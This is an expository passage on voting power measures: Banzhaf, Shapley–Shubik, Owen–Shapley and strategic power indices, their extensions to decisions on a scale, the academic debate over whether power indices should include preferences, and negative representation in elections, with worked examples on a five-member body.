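In a yes/no vote, several members can have a swing at once, or none. In the five-member body, this depends on how many of the small members vote the same way as A:

- If none does, each of the four small members has a swing and A has none.
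- If one does, A and that member have a swing.
- If two or three do, only A has a swing.
- If all four do, nobody has a swing.

With coin flips, these four cases have probabilities 1/16, 4/16, 10/16 and 1/16. The average number of members with a swing is therefore (4 + 8 + 10 + 0)/16 = 11/8, the sum of the Banzhaf indices.

The totals of the Shapley–Shubik and Banzhaf values are connected through *P*, the probability that a proposal passes when every member says yes with probability *p*. If we raise every member's probability by a tiny amount *c*, each member turns a no into a yes with probability *c*, and the result changes if that member has a swing. *P* therefore rises by *c* times the sum of the members' swing chances, so this sum is the slope of *P*. As *p* goes from 0 to 1, *P* also goes from 0 to 1, so its average slope is 1, which is the total of the Shapley–Shubik values. The total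 of the Banzhaf values is the slope at *p* = 1/2, where *P* usually rises faster than average.

Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam's result that sensitivities add up to 1 has the same structure, except that every opinion rises by a small amount instead of every voter's probability of voting yes. The outcome always rises by the same amount as the opinions, so the sensitivities add up to 1 at every step, not just on average.

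In an electorate of a million, the slope at one half is about 800, so raising everyone's yes-probability from 50% to 50.01% would raise the proposal's chance of passing by about 8 percentage points.

### Pushing one opinion from end to end

*Measuring Voting Power in Convex Policy Spaces* extends both indices to bodies that choose a point on a scale from 0 to 1, and *Importance in systems with interval decisions* (Kurz, 2018) develops these extensions further. Both extensions assume that opinions are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere on the scale.

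A voter's extended Banzhaf index is the distance the outcome moves when that voter's opinion changes from 0 to 1 and the others' opinions stay fixed, averaged over all possible opinions of the others. If 0 and 1 were the only possible opinions and outcomes, the distance would be 1 when the voter has a swing and 0 otherwise, so the average would be the ordinary Banzhaf index.

Under the weighted median, the result for A is 3/5, not the 7/8 we might therefore expect. This follows from Kurz's definition. If A's opinion is 0, A's three votes and the vote of the lowest of the other four make a majority, so the outcome is the lowest of the four opinions. If A's opinion is 1, the outcome is the highest of them. Pushing A's opinion from 0 to 1 therefore moves the outcome from the lowest of the four to the highest. Four independent opinions divide the scale into five parts of equal average length,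 so the lowest opinion averages 1/5 and the highest 4/5. The distance between them averages 3/5.

B can move the outcome only if A's opinion is the lowest or highest of the other four, which happens half of the time. B can then move the outcome between A's opinion and the one next to it, and the distance between them is 1/5 of the scale on average. B's index is therefore 1/2 × 1/5 = 1/10.

These are the Shapley–Shubik values. As a voter's opinion is pushed from one end of the scale to the other, the total distance the outcome moves is the sum of its small movements, each equal to the sensitivity at that point times the small change in opinion. On a scale of length 1 with all opinions equally likely, this sum is the average sensitivity. The end-to-end index is therefore the average opinion-sensitivity under any rule whose outcome moves without jumps, not only the weighted median. Under the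 weighted median, this average equals the Shapley–Shubik index.

Kurz cites two results showing that the end-to-end index depends on how a yes/no rule is extended to opinions between 0 and 1. For a majority rule, the *Choquet integral* gives the length of the stretch on which the yes side wins, and hence the weighted median. Owen's *multilinear extension* treats each opinion as the member's probability of saying yes, and its outcome is the probability that the proposal passes. The end-to-end index gives the Shapley–Shubik index for the Choquet integral and the Banzhaf index for the multilinear extension.

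With the opinions 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, the weighted median is 0.4 and the multilinear extension gives 0.404. These outcomes are nearly equal, but a small change in A's opinion has no effect on the weighted median and moves the multilinear extension's outcome by 0.84 times the change. The multilinear extension treats each member's opinion as a separate probability of voting yes, which is Straffin's independence assumption.

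### Announcing opinions one at a time

In the extension of the Shapley–Shubik index, voters announce their opinions in a random order. Before anyone speaks, the outcome can be anywhere on the scale, and each announcement may narrow the range of possible outcomes. A voter's index is the average amount by which their announcement shortens this range.

Suppose the five members announce their opinions in the order A, B, C, D, E, on a scale from 0 to 10 million. A's opinion of 3 million rules nothing out, because the other four can still outvote A. After B announces 4 million, the outcome must lie between 3 and 4 million, so B narrows the range of possible outcomes from 10 million to 1 million. C and D, at 6 and 7 million, do not narrow it further. E removes the last million of the range by fixing the outcome at 4 million.

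The amounts removed always add up to the whole scale, so the index adds up to 1 under every rule of this kind. The 2013 paper conjectured this, and Kurz, Moyouwou and Touyem (2019) proved it in *An Axiomatization of the Shapley-Shubik Index for Interval Decisions*.

For the weighted median, the 2013 paper states without proof that this index is the ordinary Shapley–Shubik index. The cut-point argument gives a reason. Each cut-point defines a yes/no question, and the member whose announcement settles it removes that cut-point from the range. If members vote yes or no in random order, a member's chance of settling the result is their Shapley–Shubik index, whatever the probability of a yes. The average over all cut-points is therefore the same index.

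A's chance of settling a question by coin-flip votes depends on A's place in the order.

| A's place | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that A settles the result | 0 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 7/8 | 7/8 | 3/5 |

Kurz points out that the Banzhaf index is based only on the orders in which the voter comes last, and last place gives 7/8. A voter who speaks early leaves more of the outcome open, so the average over all places is lower.

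The four axioms that single out the Shapley–Shubik index for yes/no rules do not single out an index for rules on a scale. The 2013 paper conjectured that they would, but Kurz and colleagues found counterexamples in 2019. One counterexample replaces the random opinions with a fixed opinion, such as 1/2, that every member announces. For example, if the outcome is the first voter's opinion times the square of the second's, random opinions give the two voters index values of 5/12 and 7/12, while fixed opinions of 1/2 give them 3/8 and 5/8. Both methods satisfy all four axioms, so the 2019 paper adds two more to single out the version with random opinions.

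### The measures side by side

Under the weighted average, moving A's opinion from one end of the scale to the other shifts the outcome by 3/7 of the scale. A's announcement also narrows the range of possible outcomes by 3/7 of the scale, wherever A comes in the order. Both amounts equal A's opinion-sensitivity under that rule.

| Measure | A | B, C, D, E (each) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banzhaf index | 7/8 (0.875) | 1/8 (0.125) | 11/8 |
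| Normalised Banzhaf index | 7/11 (0.636) | 1/11 (0.091) | 1 |
| Shapley–Shubik index | 3/5 (0.600) | 1/10 (0.100) | 1 |
| Average opinion-sensitivity, weighted median | 3/5 (0.600) | 1/10 (0.100) | 1 |
| Kurz's end-to-end index, weighted median | 3/5 (0.600) | 1/10 (0.100) | 1 |
| Opinion-sensitivity, weighted average | 3/7 (0.429) | 1/7 (0.143) | 1 |

The normalised Banzhaf index is close to the Shapley–Shubik index here because the body is small. When one large member faces many tiny ones, the two indices differ greatly, and only the Shapley–Shubik index equals the large member's average sensitivity under the weighted median.

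### What the equality requires of the rule

The equality depends on the outcome being the point where the yes side stops winning. It fails if the outcome is the weighted average, because A's sensitivity is then 3/7 instead of 3/5. It also fails with an agenda setter. In Napel and Widgrén's example, the Shapley–Shubik index gives each of the five voters 1/5, but each voter's average sensitivity is 0.15.

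A larger majority requirement causes a subtler problem. If the five-member body needs 5 of its 7 votes to change its spending, the yes side stops winning at 3 million. Counting from the low end gives 6 million instead, and no other amount can get 5 votes against an amount between 3 and 6 million. Suppose the town now spends 5 million. A and B want to spend less and have 4 votes, while the other three want to spend more and have 3, so nothing changes. A small change in any member's opinion has no effect, so all five sensitivities are 0, but the Shapley–Shubik index still gives A 3/5.

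Kurz and colleagues avoid this in their work on fair representation by assuming that the status quo is so far from everyone's opinion that all members want to move away from it. Members then join the coalition for change in order from most to least enthusiastic, and the last member needed sets the outcome. Under this assumption, the equality also holds when a larger majority is required. It is a strong assumption for a body that revises an existing budget or tax rate every year.

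The end-to-end index needs one more condition, because it measures the effect of moving an opinion across the whole scale, including parts where opinions rarely fall. Suppose all opinions are uniformly distributed between 0.4 and 0.6. The lowest and highest of the four small members' opinions are then 0.12 apart on average, so A's end-to-end index falls from 0.6 to 0.12. A's average sensitivity stays at 0.6, because it is averaged only over positions where A's opinion can fall.

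### What the equality requires of the opinions

Voters with different distributions of opinion are not equally likely to take each place in the order. *Measuring Voting Power in Convex Policy Spaces* gives an example with three equal voters, the median rule and a scale from −1 to 1. The first voter's opinion is most likely to lie near the centre, with density ¾(1 − *x*²), and the other two voters' opinions near the ends, with density ⅜(1 + *x*²). The first voter's opinion is the median with probability 179/420, or 43%, and each of the others' with probability 241/840, or 29%. (The paper's printed figures contain an error, since they add up to 1/8 instead of 1.) The Shapley–Shubik index is 1/3 for all three.

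Correlation between opinions does not by itself break the equality. If every member's opinion moves by the same amount, the order of the opinions stays the same, and so does each member's chance of being pivotal. Kurz and colleagues report a matching result for members who vote yes or no in a random order. The votes can depend on each other, as long as any two combinations with the same number of yes votes are equally likely. Shared swings in opinion make the square-root formula wrong for large electorates, but they do not break the equality if they affect all voters alike.

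The equality fails if some members' opinions are closer to each other than to the rest. Suppose B, C, D and E always hold almost the same opinion, and A's opinion varies independently of theirs. The four together have a majority, so the outcome is the opinion of whichever of them is nearest to A. A's average sensitivity is 0 instead of 3/5, and the others have 1/4 each.

Suppose instead that E always wants almost the same as A, while B, C and D have independent opinions. A and E have 4 votes together, so the outcome is always the opinion of one of them. Half of the time the pair is at an end of the line, and A and E are then equally likely to be the weighted median. Otherwise the pair is between other members, and A is the weighted median. The average sensitivities are therefore 3/4 for A, 1/4 for E and 0 for B, C and D. B, C, D and E have one vote each, and the Shapley–Shubik index gives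 each of them 1/10.

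## Voters whose positions are known, and whether power should depend on them

The Shapley–Shubik index treats every order of the voters as equally likely, which makes sense if nobody knows the voters' positions. Often the positions are known, and in 1989 Guillermo Owen and Lloyd Shapley published an index that counts only the orders those positions allow.

### The Owen–Shapley index

When opinions lie on a line, voters can come to support a proposal in only two orders. If the proposal raises spending, members support it in order from the one who wants to spend the most to the one who wants to spend the least. If it cuts spending, the order is reversed. A voter's Owen–Shapley index is the probability that the voter is pivotal when both orders are equally likely.

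With opinions of 3, 4, 6, 7 and 9 million, the five members line up as E, D, C, B, A in one direction and A, B, C, D, E in the other. In both orders, B brings the total to the four votes needed, so B's index is 1 and everyone else's is 0. The members' opinion-sensitivities under the weighted median are equal to these indices. A larger majority requirement can split the index between two voters. If seven voters, A to G, stand in alphabetical order along the line and a proposal needs five votes, C is pivotal in one direction and E in the other, so each has an index of 1/2.

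Owen and Shapley designed their index mainly for opinions with several dimensions. It is the probability that a voter is the median when voters are ordered by their positions along a random direction. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam consider an outcome that combines the medians along a random set of perpendicular axes. They show that a voter's sensitivities along those axes add up, on average, to the index times the number of dimensions.

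### Opinions with noise

It is hard to believe that B has all the power in the five-member body and A, with three votes, has none. Stefano Benati and Giuseppe Marzetti traced this result to the assumption that almost every order has probability zero. In 2013 they proposed giving each voter's opinion a fixed part and a random part. A councillor who usually wants to spend 4 million might want 3.5 million on one occasion and 5 million on another. Many orders are then possible, and a voter's index is the probability that the voter is the median voter.

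Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam prove that this index equals opinion-sensitivity if the outcome is the median of the noisy opinions. In their model, two candidates compete in a large electorate, each citizen votes for the candidate nearer to their noisy opinion, and both candidates therefore adopt the median *m* of those opinions. Let *x*ᵢ be the fixed part of voter *i*'s opinion and *f* be the density of the noise, which is the same for everyone. We can derive the sensitivity in four steps.

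1. At the outcome *m*, the expected number of voters below *m* is half of the electorate.
2. If *x*ᵢ rises by a tiny amount *c*, voter *i*'s chance of being below *m* falls by *c* times *f*(*m* − *x*ᵢ).
3. If *m* rises by a tiny amount *d*, the expected number of voters below it rises by *d* times the sum of *f*(*m* − *x*ⱼ) over all voters *j*.
4. The two changes must cancel, so *d*/*c*, which is voter *i*'s opinion-sensitivity, is

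*f*(*m* − *x*ᵢ) / (*f*(*m* − *x*₁) + … + *f*(*m* − *x*ₙ)).

This ratio is also the probability that voter *i* is the median voter, the one whose noisy opinion lands at *m*. The numerator measures how often voter *i*'s opinion lands there, and the denominator does the same for the whole electorate.

In a small body, the median varies with the noise, but the equality still holds on average because a voter's sensitivity is 1 when they are the median voter and 0 otherwise.

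Suppose an electorate consists of five equal groups with opinions at −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and the noise follows a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1. By symmetry, *m* is 0. The height of the curve is 0.399 at distance 0, 0.242 at distance 1 and 0.054 at distance 2. The five heights add up to 0.991, so the centre group's share of the total sensitivity is 0.399/0.991, or about 0.40. The other rows of the table are calculated the same way for different amounts of noise.

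| Standard deviation of the noise | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.79 | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Without noise, the centre group has all the power, as in the Owen–Shapley index. With very large noise, the voters' fixed opinions hardly affect their order, so all orders are about equally likely and the groups have equal shares. As noise grows in the five-member body, A's power rises from 0 to its Shapley–Shubik value of 3/5, and B's falls from 1 to its Shapley–Shubik value of 1/10. Accordingly, Pitz and Ferraz (2026) describe Benati and Marzetti's framework in *Cohesion-Sensitive Power Indices* as running between the Shapley value and the index without noise.

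As normally distributed noise grows in a large electorate, the outcome moves from the median of the fixed opinions towards their average, which is why the voters' sensitivities become equal. The intermediate rule between the median and the average is also a noisy median, where the noise follows a Student's *t* distribution with two degrees of freedom.

The centre group's share can therefore be anything from 0.2 to 1, depending on the amount of noise, which the theory doesn't specify. The index also assumes that the body chooses some kind of median. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam consider this plausible for assemblies of elected officials, but less so for mass elections, in which citizens sometimes vote for the candidate farther from their opinion or stay at home. Unlike opinion-sensitivity, the index can never be negative, because it is a probability.

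### The case against indices without preferences

Some political scientists have argued that a power index is of little use if it leaves out what the voters want. Garrett and Tsebelis made this case against applying power indices to the European Union (EU), most fully in *Why Resist the Temptation to Apply Power Indices to the European Union?* (1999). Their argument has four steps.

1. The purpose of studying power in the EU is to explain its decisions.
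2. Those decisions depend on what the governments want.
3. They also depend on the procedure, especially on who makes the proposals.
4. Power indices ignore preferences or handle them in ways that give unstable results, and they cannot represent procedures. They therefore cannot explain the decisions.

Any five of the seven voters above can pass a proposal, so there are 21 winning groups of five, and each voter's Banzhaf index is 15/64. Only three of these groups have no gaps on the line: A to E, B to F, and C to G. Suppose the status quo lies to the left of A, and the proposal lies between E and F. If A supports the move to the right, so does everyone else, because they all want to go at least as far right as A. The same reasoning applies to B. Only C, in the group C to G, could credibly refuse. Garrett and Tsebelis would count only such feasible coalitions, because, as they wrote in 1996,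 coalitions "do not form like a motion of gas molecules in a container".

Felsenthal and Machover object to imposing this condition only on the yes-voters. If each voter decides by comparing the proposal with the status quo, the no-voters must also form a group without gaps. On a line, a cut-point therefore separates the two sides.

*The Strategic Power Index* (Schmidtchen and Steunenberg, 2002) gives an example in which the European Commission proposes a policy and each of five Council members can veto it. Suppose the status quo is 0, the Commission wants 5, and the Council members want 3, 6, 7, 8 and 9. The member at 3 accepts anything up to 6, and the others accept 5 too, so the Commission proposes 5 and gets it. Because all six must agree, the Shapley–Shubik index and the normalised Banzhaf index give each of them 1/6, and the Council as a whole 5/6. But the Commission chose the policy,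 and a small change in any Council member's opinion would not have changed it.

In a second article, *More Reasons to Resist the Temptation of Power Indices*, Garrett and Tsebelis add that treating all possible "states of the world" as equally likely makes the results depend on how researchers divide those states. If the possibilities are "spend less" and "spend more", each has probability 1/2. Splitting "spend more" into "a little more" and "much more" raises the probability of spending more to 2/3.

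Napel and Widgrén agree that preferences and procedures are essential for explaining particular decisions. But they reject Garrett and Tsebelis's call for a moratorium on index-based studies, because not every question is about explaining decisions. Like Felsenthal and Machover, they would ignore the countries' changeable interests when asking which voting weights in the Council are fair.

Their agenda-setter model, in which the setter has more than four times the power of a voter, also answers the third step, because its measure of power takes account of who makes the proposals. Garrett and Tsebelis's objection is therefore sound against the Banzhaf and Shapley–Shubik indices as explanations of EU decisions, but not against every possible index. The complaint about equally likely states is harder to answer, since the model's figures also depend on the assumption that opinions are spread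 evenly over the scale.

### Power, luck and success

The Commission example also shows why getting one's way is poor evidence of power. The Council members at 6 and 9 have the same veto, but the member at 6 is much closer to the outcome of 5 because of luck, which Brian Barry distinguished from power in his 1980 article "Is it Better to be Powerful or Lucky?". A voter's *success* is getting the outcome they want, whether through their own influence or because others want the same thing. Braham (2004), in *Essays on Power, Freedom, and Success*, gives the extreme case of a slave who always succeeds because his preferences always match his master's, but who has no power at all.

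For yes/no votes, Penrose found a simple relation between the two. Suppose a voter says yes with probability one half, independently of the others. If the voter has a swing, the result always matches their vote. If the voter has no swing, the result is already fixed, and the vote matches it half of the time. With β as the chance of a swing,

chance of success = β + (1 − β)/2 = 1/2 + β/2.

If every voter flips a coin, β is the Banzhaf index. In the five-member body, A is on the winning side with probability 15/16 and each small member with probability 9/16. The same probability for Luxembourg in 1958 was 1/2. In this model every voter has the same luck, and any success above one half comes from power.

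The formula fails when a voter's vote tends to agree with the others'. Suppose each member of the five-member body votes yes with probability 0.9, and an onlooker without a vote wants a yes with the same probability. Votes and wishes are still independent, but they usually agree because everyone leans towards yes.

| | Chance of a swing | Success by Penrose's formula | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|
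| A | 0.34 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| B, C, D, E (each) | 0.07 | 0.54 | 0.89 |
| Onlooker | 0 | 0.50 | 0.87 |

The onlooker succeeds almost as often as B. If we inferred power from success here, we would overestimate everyone's influence and the onlooker's most of all.

### Measuring power by distance from the outcome

In 1999, Bernard Steunenberg, Dieter Schmidtchen and Christian Koboldt proposed the *strategic power index* in response to Garrett and Tsebelis. It includes preferences, procedures and strategy. First, the researcher works out the equilibrium outcome for every possible combination of opinions and status quo. With eight positions on a scale and three players, there are already 8⁵ = 32,768 combinations, because the status quo and an outsider without any rights also need positions. The researcher then calculates the average distance Δ between the outcome and each player's opinion. Finally,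 the index compares a player's average distance with the outsider's:

strategic power index = (Δ of the outsider − Δ of the player) / Δ of the outsider.

A player who always gets their favourite outcome scores 1, and one who does no better than the outsider scores 0. Schmidtchen and Steunenberg explain that averaging over all combinations is meant to remove luck, since a player who is lucky in one combination will be unlucky in another.

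Napel and Widgrén object that average distance measures average success, and that averaging removes luck only under special assumptions. Their counterexample is the little brother in the group of boys, who has no vote but usually likes what the leader likes.

We can quantify this with the agenda-setter model. The boys choose the length of an outing on a scale from 0 (staying at home) to 1 (the whole afternoon). The leader makes one proposal, which needs the votes of four of the five other boys. Each boy's preferred length is uniformly distributed over the scale and independent of the others', except that half of the time the little brother wants exactly what the leader wants.

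| | Average distance from the outcome | Strategic power index | Average opinion-sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 0.112 | 0.65 | 0.625 |
| Each voting boy | 0.292 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Little brother | 0.217 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Unrelated outsider | 0.321 | 0 | 0 |

The little brother scores more than three times as high as a boy with a vote, and would still score higher even if he shared the leader's wishes only one time in seven.

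Schmidtchen and Steunenberg reply that their framework assumes independent opinions, so cases like this fall outside it. Napel and Widgrén report that the two also suggested comparing each player with a separate outsider. If that outsider's wishes are related to the leader's in the same way as the little brother's, the little brother scores 0. This change removes the luck of having similar opinions from the score, but the index then needs a good model of how opinions are related.

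Even then, success can be a poor guide to influence. In the earlier example with voters at 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, the voter at 0.3 limits a leader who wants 0.8 to an outcome of 0.6. That voter is indifferent between 0.6 and staying at home, and so gains nothing from the outcome they determined. The voter at 0.6 has no influence, yet gets their favourite outcome. Widgrén and Napel (2002), in *The Power of a Spatially Inferior Player*, found more generally that when the pivotal voter in their agenda-setting model affects the outcome, that voter gains the least of anyone in the winning coalition.

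There is one setting in which the strategic power index does measure influence. Felsenthal and Machover assume that opinions, proposals and the status quo are independent and spread evenly over a perfectly symmetric space, such as a circle or a pair of points. Let *R* be the average distance from a voter's opinion to the worse of the two alternatives, and *r* the average distance to the better one. Everyone votes for the nearer alternative, which makes the votes coin flips, so a voter ends up at distance *r* with probability 1/2 + β/2 and at distance *R* otherwise. The strategic power index then works out as

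β(*R* − *r*)/(*R* + *r*),

a constant multiple of the Banzhaf index. If the space has only two points, *r* is 0 and the two indices are equal. The proof relies on Penrose's formula, so it shows that the strategic power index measures influence when success and influence are tied together. Schmidtchen and Steunenberg welcomed the result but pointed out that it treats proposals as random, whereas in their own models an agenda setter chooses them strategically.

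Schmidtchen and Steunenberg (2011) argued again for the strategic power index in *On the Possibility of a Preference-based Power Index*. In *Aspects of Power Overlooked by Power Indices*, Nurmi concludes that indices based on distance from the outcome are in some circumstances as misleading as the classical ones.

### Power as a capacity

The arguments so far concern how to include preferences in a power index. Braham and Holler (2005), in *The Impossibility of a Preference-Based Power Index*, argue that any attempt to do so is mistaken.

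1. To have power is to be able to affect an outcome. A voter has power if some action open to them would make a difference.
2. What people are able to do does not depend on what they want to do.
3. A measure of a person's power must therefore leave out that person's own preferences about the outcome.

They call this conclusion the "core theorem" of power measurement, though they say it is not formally a theorem. Most of their argument supports the second premise.

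They first distinguish being unwilling from being unable. In their example, Robinson Crusoe has a computer on his island that contains *Treasure Island* and a Wagner opera. He always reads the book because he dislikes Wagner, but he is still able to watch the opera.

Braham and Holler argue that power does not depend on preferences, even if a person who cannot *want* to do something is unable to do it. They describe this inability as a phobia. If a phobia really makes an action impossible, we should remove that action from the list of available actions, which changes the situation we are analysing.

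Having an ability is different from using it. Salt is soluble even if nobody ever puts it in water. The US Congress can override a president's veto with a two-thirds majority even if the president never vetoes anything.

Widgrén and Napel give an example with three players, A, B and C. A decision passes if A and at least one of the others support it, and the winners divide 100 dollars. If A offers B one dollar, B does best to accept, because A could make the same offer to C. Widgrén and Napel conclude that B and C are practically powerless. Their "strict power index" gives B and C 0 each, while the Banzhaf index gives them 1/4 each. Braham and Holler reply that B can still refuse and merely has no reason to do so.

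### Napel and Widgrén's reply

Napel and Widgrén (2005), in *The Possibility of a Preference-Based Power Index*, argue that the classical indices treat people like objects. Engineers use the Banzhaf formula to measure how much a machine's reliability depends on one of its parts, and the probability assumptions behind the Banzhaf and Shapley–Shubik indices are essentially those physicists use for particles. Voters, unlike machine parts or particles, anticipate what others will do. This makes little difference in a referendum with millions of voters, but it matters in a small body with high stakes.

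Their main objection is to the second premise. What a person can achieve depends on how others act, which can depend on what those others think the person wants. Their example is Muammar Gaddafi, the Libyan leader, whose options widened when the US government responded to a change in his aims.

Napel and Widgrén also distinguish between having a disposition and how strong it is. Some salts are more soluble than others, for example, and plutonium is a far more dangerous carcinogen than the xenon-133 that hospitals use in scans. Measuring a voter's power requires weighting the situations in which the voter could make a difference, and Napel and Widgrén want to give more weight to the likely ones. Braham and Holler can't avoid choosing weights by leaving out preferences, because the Banzhaf index also uses weights, giving every combination of votes the same one.

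Napel and Widgrén are less convincing about phobias. They argue that no sharp line separates physical from mental constraints, because a claustrophobic person and one who wants exercise both take the stairs, and strong dislike shades gradually into phobia. But a gradual transition does not show that the two ends are the same, and the person who wants exercise can use the lift.

Napel and Widgrén agree with Braham and Holler that power concerns outcomes, not the satisfaction people get from them. In Napel and Widgrén's framework, preferences help determine which outcomes can occur and how likely they are, and a voter's power is their effect on the outcome. The little brother therefore has no power under either approach. Braham and Holler replied again in *Power and Preferences Again* (2005).

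### Leaving out only the voter's own opinion

Braham and Holler exclude only the preferences of the person whose power they are measuring, and leave the role of other people's preferences for another occasion. A measure could therefore be consistent with their conclusion and still use what we know about other people's preferences.

In the five-member body, A's opinion-sensitivity is 0, although A could produce any outcome from 4 to 9 million by changing their opinion. By Braham and Holler's standard, the 0 reflects A's present wish, not A's ability. We can remove the effect of that wish by letting A's opinion fall anywhere between 0 and 10 million with equal probability, while the others keep theirs. The outcome then follows A's opinion between 4 and 9 million, which is half of the scale, so A's average sensitivity is 0.5. The same calculation gives B 0.3 and each of the others 0.1.

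The table compares this with the Owen–Shapley index and a cohesion-weighted Banzhaf index of the kind Pitz and Ferraz study, in which a coalition is more likely the closer its members' opinions are. Here a coalition's weight is 1 minus the distance between its two most extreme members, measured as a fraction of the scale's length.

| Member | Opinion (millions) | Banzhaf | Cohesion-weighted Banzhaf | Owen–Shapley | Average sensitivity, own opinion unknown |
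|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0.875 | 0.84 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 4 | 0.125 | 0.15 | 1 | 0.3 |
| C | 6 | 0.125 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.1 |
| D | 7 | 0.125 | 0.11 | 0 | 0.1 |
| E | 9 | 0.125 | 0.11 | 0 | 0.1 |

The last three columns use the same opinions but differ on whether A or B is more powerful, which supports Garrett and Tsebelis's complaint that adding preferences to an index gives unstable results. However, the results differ because each column measures something different. The cohesion-weighted index describes yes/no votes on unknown proposals, the Owen–Shapley index measures the effect of a small change from the members' present opinions, and the last column measures what each member could achieve with any opinion.

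Other voters' preferences can also reduce a voter's power to zero. Pitz and Ferraz apply their indices to the German Bundestag and the French National Assembly, including scenarios in which the other parties refuse to work with a particular party. If every winning coalition that includes that party has a weight of 0, the party's power is 0 whatever its own preferences, even though its seats would complete some majorities.

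We can leave out a voter's own opinion when measuring its power only if nobody else reacts to that opinion. In the five-member body, the others' reports do not depend on what A wants, because nobody gains by misreporting under the weighted median. But the Commission adjusts its proposal to the Council member who is hardest to please. If that member wants 3, the Commission proposes 5, so the member chooses between 5 and the status quo of 0. If the member wants 2, the highest policy it will accept is 4, so it chooses between 4 and 0. The member has the same veto in both cases, but the outcomes it can choose between depend on what it wants, as Napel and Widgrén argue.

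## When an opinion shift moves the outcome the opposite way

The Banzhaf and Shapley–Shubik indices can never be negative, because both count swings. A voter's contribution would be negative only if a set of voters won without that voter and lost once that voter joined. Under the rules the indices describe, an extra yes vote never defeats a proposal.

Opinion-sensitivity can be negative, because a change in voters' opinions can also change whether they vote. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam call it *negative representation* when the outcome shifts in the opposite direction to the change in opinion.

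### A voter who stays home

Suppose nine citizens elect a mayor. The challenger stands at −1 on a left–right scale and the incumbent at 2, and the incumbent keeps the office in a tie. Each citizen votes for the nearer candidate, but stays home if that candidate is more than 3 units away. Five citizens are nearer to the challenger, who wins 5 to 4.

One of the five has an opinion of −3. If it moves to −5, the citizen is 4 away from the challenger and stays home. The vote is now 4–4, so the incumbent wins. The opinion has moved 2 to the left and the outcome 3 to the right, a ratio of −1.5.

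The citizen's ballot is as powerful as before, because the other eight are split 4–4 and a vote for the challenger would still elect the challenger. The citizen has a swing in both cases but no longer uses it. MIT News' *Study uses physics to explain democratic elections* describes the same pattern in a large electorate choosing between a centre-left and a far-right candidate. If opinion moves left, more far-left voters may stay home, and the far-right candidate may win.

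Whether an opinion shift can move the outcome the opposite way depends on why citizens stay home. Political scientists distinguish *alienation*, when both candidates are too far away, from *indifference*, when the two seem about equally good. Suppose a citizen's opinion moves from the far left to the far right while the candidates stay where they are. A citizen who abstains out of indifference first votes left, then stays home, then votes right, and each change helps the right candidate. A citizen who abstains out of alienation stays home at both ends of the scale, so moving right from the far left first gives the left candidate an extra vote.

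### A preference that fades with distance

Real candidates also adjust their positions to the voters. In Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam's model, two candidates compete for votes, and a curve *u* gives the value a citizen places on a candidate at each distance from the citizen's own opinion. The *utility-difference* assumption is that the citizen's probability of supporting one candidate over the other depends on the difference between the two values.

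In the simplest case, a citizen with opinion *x* adds an amount proportional to *u*(*x* − *y*₁) − *u*(*x* − *y*₂) to the first candidate's expected lead, where *y*₁ and *y*₂ are the candidates' positions and *u*(*x* − *y*) is the value the citizen places on position *y*. The expected lead is therefore proportional to the total value citizens place on *y*₁ minus the total they place on *y*₂. Each candidate does best by maximising their own total, whatever the other does, so both choose the position with the highest total value, and that position is the outcome.

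If value falls with the square of the distance, the outcome is the average opinion. But this assumption gives the strongest preferences to the most distant citizens. Between candidates at 1 and 2, a citizen at 10 would have a preference more than five times as strong as a citizen at 3. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam also consider a bell-shaped curve of width *a*:

*u* = e^(−*d*²/2*a*²),

where *d* is the distance between citizen and candidate. Citizens far from both candidates place almost no value on either, so they have little reason to vote.

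A citizen's sensitivity is proportional to how strongly the curve bends downwards at their distance from the outcome. For the bell curve, this is

(1 − *d*²/*a*²) · e^(−*d*²/2*a*²).

| Distance from the outcome | 0 | 0.5*a* | *a* | 1.5*a* | √3·*a* | 2*a* | 3*a* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, relative to a citizen at the outcome | 1 | 0.66 | 0 | −0.41 | −0.45 | −0.41 | −0.09 |

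A citizen pulls hardest on the outcome at distance *a*, where the bell curve is steepest. If a citizen closer than *a* moves away, their pull strengthens and the outcome moves in the same direction as they do. If the citizen is already farther than *a*, moving away weakens their pull, so the outcome moves in the opposite direction. This reverse effect is greatest at √3·*a*, or about 1.73*a*. Shifts by very distant citizens barely affect the outcome.

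Suppose the five-member body elects a park commissioner instead of setting the budget itself. Two candidates compete for its 7 votes, and *a* is 2 million. The outcome is 3.90 million.

| Member | Votes | Opinion (millions) | Opinion-sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 0.88 |
| B | 1 | 4 | 0.40 |
| C | 1 | 6 | −0.02 |
| D | 1 | 7 | −0.17 |
| E | 1 | 9 | −0.09 |

The values still add up to 1, so the positive ones add up to more than 1. If D's opinion rises by 100,000, the outcome falls by about 17,000.

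D's participation still raises the outcome, which would be 3.59 million without D. With D, it is 4.00 million if D wants 6 million, 3.90 million if D wants 7 million and 3.64 million if D wants 9 million. Negative representation means that D raises spending by less when D wants more of it, but D still does better by taking part than by staying away.

The result doesn't depend on the exact formula. Any curve that falls from a peak and flattens out must bend upwards somewhere, and citizens at that distance have negative sensitivity.

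### Why a jump requires negative representation

Huang and colleagues call an election *unstable* if an arbitrarily small change in the citizens' opinions can cause a sizable jump in the outcome. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam prove that every unstable election contains negatively represented opinions. The proof is easiest to follow in reverse, by showing that an election without negative representation cannot jump. It needs two premises:

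- No opinion is negatively represented, so the outcome never falls when an opinion rises.
- The election is translationally invariant, so if every opinion rises by *c*, the outcome also rises by *c*.

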